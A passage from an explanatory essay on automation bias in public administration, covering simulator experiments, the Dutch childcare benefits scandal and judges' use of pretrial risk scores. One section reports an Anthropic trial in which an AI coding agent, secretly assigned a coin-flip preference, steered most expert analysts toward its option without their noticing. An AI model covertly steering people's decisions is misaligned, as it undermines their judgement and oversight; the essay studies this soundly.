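This result is reassuring about arbitrary differences between models, but it is not quite a test of automation bias. Nobody knows which applicants the university should have admitted, so the experiment cannot show that officers caught errors. The result would have been the same whether officers thought carefully about each score or ignored the scores altogether. The score also had a limited role. It could affect which files officers read first, but it did not reject anyone or recommend an outcome, and officers had essays and recommendation letters to read. Software has much more power in Maria's benefits office, where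 a payment stops unless somebody intervenes.

Lee and colleagues note that other field studies, including some of judges and child-protection staff, often find weaker effects than the models' behaviour alone would suggest. In one, a randomised trial of student advising at Georgia State University, about two-thirds of advisers' interventions were plausibly based on something other than the algorithm. But they also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. If officials override often but in the wrong cases, a high override rate is a poor measure of how well they are checking.

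The 41% and 65% from the simulator should not be applied to a government office. Officials might do better because they usually know their subject, may have longer than a few seconds, and in some cases care what happens to the person in the file. They might also do worse. The students had a perfect instrument a few centimetres away, whereas an official may have to telephone a hospital to find out that a recommendation is wrong. The students also used the aid for little more than an hour, while an official may use the same software for years. The simulator experiment does show that people can neglect reliable evidence because of an automated aid, even after a warning and when nobody forbids them to disagree. An agency that relies on human review should have to show that its own staff do better than the students did.

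### Professionals using language models

Unlike a risk score, a language model can give arguments for its answer and do much of the work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, tended to get it wrong. Consultants with access to the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. Current models would probably solve that problem, but the result shows that plausible text can mislead professionals about work within their own field.

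In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial involving choices with no single correct answer. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative with the help of an AI coding agent, and recommended whether to expand or end an advisory programme for farms. The analysis required four decisions, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

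A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. The agent made the best honest case it could for that option. According to the German news site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions not to falsify data and to change its mind if the data were clearly against the option.

Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

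The coin flip also gave the agent a preferred final recommendation. The effect of this preference was 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance with so few participants. But in an exploratory analysis, the options the agent had favoured were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. If that result holds up, an AI agent may influence a decision mostly through earlier choices about what to measure and which cases to compare. An official who concentrates on whether she agrees with the recommendation could easily miss that influence.

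The experiment may overstate the effect, because the researchers told the agent to argue for one side, which an ordinary assistant might not do so persistently. KIberblick also reports that 17 of the 50 participants had started before the researchers registered their analysis plan. The analysts also had good reasons to listen to the agent. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65.

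Both options in this trial were defensible, so the analysts did not necessarily make errors, and an analyst who accepted a capable colleague's preference would have lost little accuracy. But discretion is the freedom to choose between acceptable outcomes, and the analysts mostly let a coin flip settle those choices without realising it. This is a minor problem when one analyst does it. If every office in a country used the same model, however, its choices between acceptable options could become national policy without any minister having chosen them, and colleagues who compared their conclusions would take their agreement as a sign that they were right.

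Nobody has run the experiment that would explain the striking gap between the admissions officers and the analysts. The most plausible reason is that the admissions score came without an argument, in a file the officers had to read anyway. The agent, however, was doing the analysis, and analysts had to argue with it to reject its suggestion. The analysts also had no real cooperative to worry about.

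### What reduces the bias

Skitka tested obvious remedies in a second simulator experiment with 144 students. Some flew alone and others in pairs, and half of them saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Neither the second person nor the prompt made a significant difference. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do, so they were not ideal monitors, but a supervisor who countersigns decisions usually has other work too.

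Skitka also compared three kinds of training. Students told that they *could* check the aid obeyed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong instructions, and those told that they *must* check it obeyed 3.31. A third group, taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, obeyed 2.59. Only this third kind of training produced a reliable improvement. Students who received it still obeyed 43% of the wrong instructions, and it did not reduce omission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic, concluding that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Training may be worthwhile, but it is weak support for a claim that an official's review will catch the software's mistakes.

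The evidence on accountability is mixed. In their 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* found that, among 52 students in a simulated combat task, those with a 60% reliable aid made more identification errors than those with an 80% reliable one, but that holding them accountable removed the difference. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on professional pilots in *Automation Bias* (1998). Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more conscientious.

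What people are accountable for probably matters as well. The students were accountable for accuracy, whereas an official may be accountable for the number of files she closes, or only for the cases where she overrides the machine.

Computer scientists have favoured explanations as a remedy, with disappointing results. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experimental studies from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants in total, and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but are often not enough to improve decisions or reduce the bias. Technical explanations can be too demanding to check, and simplistic ones can reassure people without good reason, particularly less experienced staff who know little about AI. The review excluded conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on explanations, so it may have missed some designs that work better.

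Romeo and Conti are more hopeful about getting people to verify the output themselves. They report that people are less complacent when they put more effort into verification, but more likely to trust a system too much when checking it is complicated. Both findings can hold because checking works if people do it, and they do it less when it is hard. A benefits office may therefore achieve more by putting the nurse's letter on the same screen as the recommendation than by adding a paragraph about how the program reached its answer.

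Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that forced some thought, for example by making participants decide first or wait for the AI's suggestion. The 199 participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions under these designs, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. An agency that chooses software based on what its staff like could therefore reject the most effective designs.

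People who decide first can still be swayed. In the Anthropic trial, analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. The researchers suggest that agents should ask for the user's position first, or present the strongest case for both options, but the trial did not test either. Recording first judgements would let an agency count how often its staff abandon correct ones. But officers would have to decide every case themselves before the software helps, which removes much of the saving that led the agency to buy it. Requiring first judgements on only a random sample of files would be a compromise that keeps more of that saving.

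### Whether supervising machines erodes skill

None of these experiments measured whether people's skills changed with long use of a system, but people who supervise machines may gradually lose the skill to do it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an "irony of automation", because the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets for the moments when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves and ask a person for approval as they go. The paper argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" because a reviewer with more material than she can read approves one request after another until she stops paying close attention, and because delegating the work makes her worse at judging it.

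The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues draws on other people's studies, and the evidence for its claims varies. Many studies have measured people accepting wrong suggestions. Studies of experienced software developers have also documented shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. The evidence that supervising coding agents becomes stultifying comes largely from developers' own accounts. The paper also cites a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues rightly call this initial evidence, and the study concerned writing rather than supervision. They also suggest that careless approvals could end up in training data and make future agents worse, but nobody has yet measured this in a working system.

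The central claim that months of overseeing agents make a person worse at overseeing them is still largely an inference. Surveys associate heavier use of AI with weaker critical thinking, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that comparing people at a single moment does not show that anyone's skill declined. People who find critical thinking difficult may use AI more. Better evidence comes from a study, cited by Bengio and colleagues, of doctors who perform colonoscopies. The doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of unaided examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in about 22% some months afterwards. The patients or the workload could have changed over the same period, but the study did measure people doing their real job.

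Citron's prediction that benefits workers will forget how to apply the rules unaided is of the same kind, and an agency could test it fairly easily. It would have officers decide a sample of files without the software, once before installing it and every year afterwards, and compare the results.

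## Dutch civil servants and the childcare benefits scandal

In January 2021 the Dutch cabinet resigned over the treatment of parents who claimed childcare benefits. The tax authority had falsely accused tens of thousands of them of fraud and pushed many into debt, sometimes over a missing signature. A self-learning risk model had picked some of the claims that officials checked, so people often cite the scandal as a case of civil servants trusting an algorithm too much. The official inquiries suggest that the model was discriminatory, but that the debts came mainly from rules and policies that would have been ruinous even without it.

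### How the model chose claims

The Dutch state pays up to 96% of the cost of registered childcare for parents on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the tax authority pays in advance, calculates the final entitlement afterwards and reclaims any excess. Paying before checking was a political choice, and it made the scheme easy to abuse. From 2011 politicians pressed the authority to focus on fraud. The pressure grew after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

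The tax authority introduced its risk model in 2013. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), the report of a later investigation by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how it worked. Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect claims. It then compared each new or changed claim with those examples on a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. Each indicator carried points, and the total produced a risk score between 0 and 1. According to one employee, officials manually checked the 100 claims with the highest scores each month. The benefits office said instead that officials in principle checked every claim above 0.8 and then the next highest. Its director said the aim was to catch mistakes before paying, so that parents would not face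 large repayments later.

An official who received one of these claims could look through the data, telephone the parent or ask for documents. Payment might stop in the meantime, and if the official approved the claim, the parent received the arrears. But officials could not see which indicators had produced the score. Suppose the model flagged a father's claim because his childcare centre was 40 kilometres from his home. An official who knew this could ask him about it, learn that he worked next door to the centre, and approve the claim. Without that information, the official would have to search the whole file and might take any small flaw as the reason for the high score. Amnesty International reports that parents who asked what was wrong with their claims often got no answer, which left them unable to defend themselves.

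It is hard to say whether these officials showed automation bias. The model only selected claims for checking, and checking them was the officials' job. An official would have shown bias if she had rejected a sound claim because its score was high. To measure that, the tax authority could have mixed randomly chosen claims in with the high-scoring ones, without telling officials which were which, and compared their decisions on equally good files.

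### Nationality in the model and outside it

One of the indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The director of the benefits office said that not being Dutch raised the score, although it could not produce a high score alone. Nationality is relevant to entitlement because foreigners must live in the Netherlands lawfully to receive the benefit. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so it added points even for foreigners who were entitled to the benefit. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that this use of nationality was unnecessary and discriminatory. The tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013, though the surviving documents go back only to March 2016. The authority removed the indicator in October 2018 after finding that it no longer improved the predictions.

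The model treated anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, so some accounts, including one by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, are wrong to list second nationality among the indicators. However, the tax authority still held data on the second nationalities of 1.4 million Dutch citizens in 2018, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In July 2017 it had told the investigators that it held no such data and did not select claims by nationality. In April 2019 the director conceded that the first statement was wrong and the second incomplete.

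Officials also singled out foreigners without using the model. A separate team investigated organised fraud, and after an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, the tax authority investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that managers had instructed staff to use people's nationality and appearance to judge whether they were fraud risks. Removing one indicator from the model would therefore not have ended the discrimination.

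### How small errors became large debts

Amnesty International's account of the debts draws on the parliamentary inquiry's 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, and on an official advisory committee. The tax authority could reclaim everything a parent had received and stop all future payments if she had not signed the contract with the childcare centre, or had paid her own share late or only in part.

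The poorest parents had to repay the most because they had received the largest benefits. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,500. A mother on a low income receives €12,000 in benefits and owes the centre the other €500, but pays only €300. Because she is €200 short, the tax authority reclaims the full €12,000. A parent on a high income who made the same mistake would have received about €4,160 and would have to repay that amount.

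If an official had also labelled the mother a fraudster, the office would have presumed that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence because her debt was over €3,000, and would have refused to let her repay in instalments. The office used this threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. Such a blanket policy fetters an official's discretion, and it can be applied without a computer. Managers also had to show that the money recovered through fraud detection covered its cost, which gave the office a reason to reclaim as much as possible whether or not the accusation was right.

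The model's main contribution was to direct suspicion unfairly, while law and policy determined what happened to the people under suspicion. If the office had chosen claims by lottery, the mother would still have owed €12,000 if hers was selected, but foreigners would not have faced a higher chance of selection. If the office had kept the model but reclaimed only €200, selection would have led to a delayed payment and some paperwork, which can be serious for a poor family but is seldom ruinous.

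A rough comparison also suggests that many of the parents who came forward as victims entered the system by a route other than the model. If officials received 100 claims a month from the model, it selected about 7,200 between 2013 and 2018. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward. The comparison is rough because the 0.8 rule may have added many more claims, and not everyone who came forward was necessarily a victim.

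The National Ombudsman found in 2017 that the benefits office had been disproportionately harsh, so trust in a computer did not keep everyone from noticing the harm. The advisory committee concluded that the office had deliberately sought out the limits of enforcement and gone beyond them.

### Three experiments about a teacher's job

While the scandal was unfolding, the political scientists Alon-Barkat and Busuioc were testing how Dutch people use algorithmic advice. Their study, *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (2022), asked participants to imagine that they sat on the board of a high school that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The scores were 4, 6 and 8. Half of the participants read that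 a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

The teacher with the score of 4 always had a good or mixed written evaluation, and one of her colleagues had the bad one. Participants who dismissed the teacher with the 4 had therefore followed the score against the other evidence.

The first two experiments used members of the public, who are plausible decision-makers here because Dutch school boards include volunteers. The last experiment used civil servants from ministries, local government, the police and other bodies. The table shows the share of participants who followed the score.

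| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The paper did not find automation bias, though summaries of it disagree on this, perhaps because the term appears in its subtitle. Among citizens, the differences were small enough to be due to chance, even with both samples combined. The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants.

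However, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested only whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gives the same number, which is narrower than the usual meaning of automation bias. Someone who obeys any official-looking score, whether a person or an algorithm produced it, would not count as biased on this test. Participants could also check the score without effort, because the written evaluation was in the same table. By contrast, students in Skitka's flight simulator had to look away from a moving target to read a gauge, and many didn't. The Dutch results are therefore evidence against the idea that people defer to computers as superior authorities, at least when they first encounter one, but they provide little evidence about whether a busy official would open the file to check a score.

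It is also unclear which participants made the better decision. They had been told that the score was 95% accurate but had no such figure for the personnel officer. The large majority who ignored the score may have been sensibly sceptical of the claim or may have rejected good advice.

### Selective adherence

The experiments of March 2020 and February 2021 also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice mainly when it fits one's stereotypes. Half of the participants saw a typical Dutch surname for the teacher with the lowest score, while the others saw El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. This analysis covered only the 792 citizens and 1,203 civil servants of Dutch descent. The table again shows how many followed the score and dismissed the teacher.

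| Participants and source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across human and algorithmic advice combined, 12.3% of citizens dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan surname and 8.6% dismissed the one with the Dutch surname. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that citizens followed advice selectively whether it came from a human or an algorithm, and that algorithms did not make the problem worse.

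The evidence for this is fairly thin. The effect comes from comparing groups of about 47 and 35 people. A gap that large in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time, and the result passes the usual 5% threshold only because the researchers had predicted its direction in advance. The effect also came almost entirely from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. Among those who saw an algorithm's score, the gap was one percentage point. The experiment therefore provides very little direct evidence of selective adherence to an algorithm. It also doesn't show that algorithms stop people from stereotyping, because the difference between the two patterns could itself be chance.

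The civil servants were significantly less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan surname, by 5.0% to 8.3%, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. They answered the survey between 2 and 22 February 2021, a few weeks after the cabinet had resigned, and a third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the most plausible explanation is that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. Distrust of algorithms alone would not explain the leniency, because the civil servants were also more lenient towards her when the score came from consultants.

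But the civil servants may only have given the answers they thought were acceptable. A panel linked to the government had invited them, newspapers were widely reporting that officials had discriminated against people with foreign backgrounds, and the survey showed them a Moroccan name beside a low score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc acknowledge this possibility. Anonymity would not remove it entirely, because people also like to think well of themselves. An official who showed no bias in the survey might still read the file of a real person named El Amrani more suspiciously when busy.

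Professional training could also have made civil servants fairer than the public, though the researchers doubt it because other studies have found discrimination among trained officials. The task also differed slightly, in that the civil servants always saw the lowest score beside the *best* evaluation, which made following the score harder to defend. That might explain why so few of them followed it, but not why the surname mattered. If the result among citizens was a fluke, there is no need to explain why the civil servants didn't repeat it, only why they were lenient.

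No civil servants took the test before the scandal, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Repeating it with Dutch officials several years later would show whether the effect has faded. Using real case files without telling officials they were being tested would reduce the pressure to look good. Greater awareness among individual officials would not necessarily change what their employers do. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports the data protection authority's view that "very little has changed" in government since the parliamentary inquiry.

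### The conditions in which officials check

Unlike the officials in the benefits office, the members of the imaginary school board could see the contrary evidence, had no recovery target, and could reject the score without explaining themselves to a manager.

Sztandar-Sztanderska, in *How Context Matters* (2025), argues that research on human oversight has focused on the limits of people's thinking and neglected such conditions. The study examines a profiling tool in Polish employment offices. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, staff interviewed unemployed people at a computer, which scored each entry from 0 to 8 and sorted the person into one of three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that the tool, introduced in 2014, shut many people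 out of employment programmes with no right of appeal.

The 2025 study identifies four kinds of factors that affect how well staff can oversee a system: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. In the Dutch benefits office, policy required full repayment for a small error, the organisation had to recover enough money to justify its methods, and the technology hid the reasons for a score. Training officials to resist automation bias would have changed none of these. Professional norms are harder to judge from the outside, but an official who saw herself as a fraud investigator would presumably have read a file differently from one who thought her job was to help parents get their money.

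A more recent Dutch tool avoids some of the risk model's faults. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, which helps caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare. Avola applies the written eligibility rules, as checked by legal experts, rather than predicting who might be dishonest, and a caseworker makes the final decision. The city lists Avola in a public register of algorithms, where it stresses the caseworker's role.

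The researchers asked municipal staff, ombudsman staff and civil society organisations to map how the city governs Avola and where that might fail. One participant pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide, such as whether they are short of time, or reluctant to disagree with Avola if they must then justify themselves in writing to quality-assurance staff. In one of the study's scenarios, Avola uses out-of-date personal data and wrongly finds someone ineligible. The caseworker accepts the result because she thinks the tool simply applies the law, and forgets that it may be applying the law to the wrong facts.

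These scenarios are hypothetical. The study had eight participants, none of them caseworkers, and it found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. Its most worrying finding is that the city recorded no error rate in its own assessment of the tool's effect on fundamental rights, writing that error "is so marginal that no number can be attached to it". If the city also handles complaints one at a time, which de Troya and colleagues think is possible, it could miss a fault that affects hundreds of people.

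Even a perfectly accurate Avola would apply a harsh rule as accurately as a fair one. If the childcare benefits office had used such a tool, the tool would have found the unpaid €200 and correctly reported that the mother owed €12,000.

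## Judges and child-protection staff with risk scores

Much of the evidence on how officials use risk scores in real cases comes from American criminal courts. Their records can show what an algorithm recommended, what the judge decided, and whether the defendant later missed court or was arrested again. Judges often override the algorithms, but many of these overrides seem to make decisions worse.

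### How a score reaches a judge

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. She may release him on a promise to return, attach conditions such as drug treatment, or set bail, which is money that he must deposit and may lose. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely he is to miss a court date or be arrested again before his trial. Most tools that produce these scores are simple. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which more than 40 American counties use, adds up points for nine factors, including age and past convictions.

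Risk scores are better than guesswork, though not by a wide margin. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites results for pretrial tools of between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If one defendant will get into trouble and another won't, a tool at 0.70 gives the first a higher score about 70% of the time.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes the information judges receive about defendants in a large mid-Atlantic city. Each defendant has two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The algorithm recommends detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrests, which is about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else. The judge's report also contains facts that the algorithm does not use, such as the details of the charge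 and whether the defendant is homeless. In about 8% of cases, a court officer recommends departing from the algorithm's recommendation, nearly always towards detention.

Judges may override the algorithm for any reason, but they generally decide from the report before the hearing. The hearing takes place by video and usually lasts less than five minutes, and the judge typically asks the defendant nothing. The defendant therefore has very little chance to influence the decision. The algorithm did not cause this, and removing it would not give defendants a better hearing.

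Judges in this city overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations. They released defendants in 54% of the cases where it recommended detention and detained them in 12% of the cases where it recommended release. They did take the algorithm into account, because release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation switched to detention. The count of overrides is slightly ambiguous because the researchers treat a defendant who cannot pay his bail as detained, even if the judge set bail at $2,000 and expected him to pay.

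The two rates make judges look more lenient than they were. In 1,000 cases, the algorithm would detain about 160 people, and judges released about 86 of them. But judges also detained about 100 of the 840 people it would release. They therefore released almost as many people as the algorithm recommended, but about a tenth of those they released were people it would have detained. These figures don't show whether the judges' choices were better than the algorithm's.

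### When overriding reduces errors

Suppose a decision has two possible answers, one of which is right. A system gets a share *e* of its cases wrong. An overseer corrects a share *d* of those errors, but she also spoils a share *f* of the correct outputs by overriding them. The final error rate is then

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the errors she misses, and the second is the errors she adds.

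An overseer who corrects 40% of a system's errors and wrongly changes 3% of its correct answers can raise or lower the error rate, depending on how often the system is wrong. If the system is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases, she corrects 20 of its 50 errors but wrongly changes 28.5 of its 950 correct answers, so the error rate rises from 5% to 5.85%. If it is wrong in 20% of cases, she corrects 80 of its 200 errors and wrongly changes 24 of its 800 correct answers, so the error rate falls from 20% to 14.4%.

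She is equally good at her job in both offices, and she wrongly overrides only 3% of the system's correct answers. But an accurate system gives her many more correct answers to wrongly override than errors to fix. Her overrides reduce total errors only if the system's error rate, *e*, is greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*), which for her is about 7%. With two possible answers, this means that more than half of her overrides must be right. In the office with the accurate system, 41% of them are right, compared with 77% in the other office.

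An agency that replaces a poor system with a good one may therefore turn a useful overseer into a harmful one, even if her behaviour doesn't change. The real effect could be worse, because people tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. But the formula gives every error the same weight. If one of the 20 errors she corrects would have put an innocent man in jail for a year, and the 28.5 she adds would each delay a payment by a week, most people would want to keep her.

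### What nobody knows about detained defendants

Applying the formula requires knowing which decisions were wrong, and bail records show only some of the mistakes. If a judge releases a man and the police arrest him again, her mistake is visible, but if she jails him, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

A risk algorithm can look safer than it is if it is tested in the obvious way, by counting how many low-scoring defendants got into trouble after judges released them. Judges may have jailed the most worrying low scorers, such as a man who had threatened a witness. The algorithm would have released these defendants too, but the test leaves them out.

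Angelova and colleagues get round this by using the court's rota. About 60 judges take turns staffing the court day and night, so which judge a defendant gets depends largely on when the police arrest him. The judges see similar defendants but release different shares of them. Suppose, among people below a given score, judges who release 80% see 12% get into trouble, and judges who release 90% see 13%. Extending that trend suggests 14% would get into trouble if everyone below the score went free. This gives an estimate for the algorithm that includes the people judges jailed.

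The researchers then compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 80 defendants out of 100, they compare her results with those expected from releasing the 80 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order would match its results. The comparison tests whether she can tell who is risky, regardless of how much risk she will accept.

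A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, solved the problem differently. Kosuke Imai and colleagues gave a judge the PSA's scores and recommendation in some cases, chosen at random, and withheld them in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the trial as the first real-world field experiment of its kind. Because the cases were assigned at random, the two groups should contain about the same number, *N*, of people who would behave well if released.

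Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom *N* would behave if released. Without the score, the judge releases 600 who behave and 150 who don't, which makes 150 wrong releases and *N* − 600 wrong detentions. With the score, the judge releases 620 who behave and 130 who don't, which makes 130 wrong releases and *N* − 620 wrong detentions. The judge therefore makes 40 fewer errors with the score, whatever *N* is. Nobody can calculate the total number of errors in either group, because *N* is unknown, but the trial can still show whether the score helped.

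### Judges compared with the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. On average, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same 90% and 2.4-point figures.

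The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released people at random. This estimate is much less certain than the 90%, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be below half. They estimate that 14.7% of defendants would have got into trouble if judges had released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those actually released. If so, the people in jail were on average safer than the people judges let out. This estimate also depends on extending a line beyond most of the data, although other ways of drawing the line gave similar results.

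The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did for defendants with similar scores. The two groups did not differ noticeably in experience, politics or legal training, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. The main difference seems to be how judges used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, neither of which predicted much. They also set money bail more often, while the better judges more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to race, and the better ones to mental health, addiction and ability to pay.

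Weaker judges also released fewer defendants after hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate did not fall. A defendant could therefore stay in jail because someone else had been charged with murder the day before, which the algorithm would not have factored in.

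These comparisons are tentative because the researchers could not measure each judge's performance precisely. Their "high-skill" group includes anyone with more than a one in ten chance of matching or beating the algorithm. Still, a judge's results in the first half of the period predicted her results in the second half fairly well, which would not happen if the differences were due to luck.

The algorithm did not do so well in Dane County. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from 1,891 cases in which the judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature. The table shows how often the judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation, which the judge saw in only half of the cases.

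| Judge's decision | Recommendation withheld | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| More lenient than the PSA | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Harsher than the PSA | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the PSA's recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but did not reduce errors. The judge agreed with the PSA in seven cases out of ten without seeing it, so raw agreement rates would have overstated its influence. Following the PSA in every case would have produced more errors than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have behaved without it.

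The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness from their comparison and Ben-Michael and colleagues did not. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of the Dane County cases, and the judge imposed it in 25%. Most defendants cause no trouble, so a stricter system will require cash bail unnecessarily more often, even if it ranks people well by risk. An agency has to decide how strict it wants to be before it can judge whether its staff outperform its software.

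Strictness also affects which overrides look like mistakes. Figures from the mid-Atlantic city imply that about 29% of the high-risk defendants whom judges released later got into trouble, so roughly seven in ten of these lenient overrides freed someone who did not. The harsh overrides look worse, because only about 14% of all the defendants whom the algorithm would release would have got into trouble. Judges who jailed some of them were probably wrong much more often than right. A rule that made it harder for judges to detain defendants against the algorithm's advice, but left them free to release, might prevent much of the harm while keeping most of the useful discretion.

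### Judges with other aims

Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city may consider only whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Sentencing judges may also consider how blameworthy the defendant is, which a risk score does not measure. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies Virginia, which added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison.

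Judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations to keep offenders out of jail or prison, though the score still influenced them. Offenders who barely qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But higher-risk offenders received longer sentences, so total incarceration did not change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

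One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants. Youth is among the strongest predictors of crime, so an algorithm gives a 19-year-old a high score, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac calculate that full compliance would have raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older ones. The actual increase was 4 points. In the published article, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for youth. A judge who spares the 19-year-old has made a mistake if she misjudged his risk, but not if she predicted it correctly and decided that he deserves another chance.

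The same freedom also allowed less defensible differences. Racial disparities did not clearly change statewide, but they grew in the courts that responded most to the score. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score.

According to Lee and colleagues, earlier laboratory work by Green and Chen found that risk assessments also changed how people weighed risk against other considerations. This could undermine a policy's goals even when people's predictions became more accurate. In court, for example, a judge might predict reoffending more accurately but give less thought to whether a sentence is fair.

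### Sharing the blame

People may follow an algorithm because they trust it, or because it protects them. Kentucky offered a rare chance to tell these motives apart. Judges there already received a low, moderate or high risk level for each defendant. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation not to set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, without changing how it calculated the risk.

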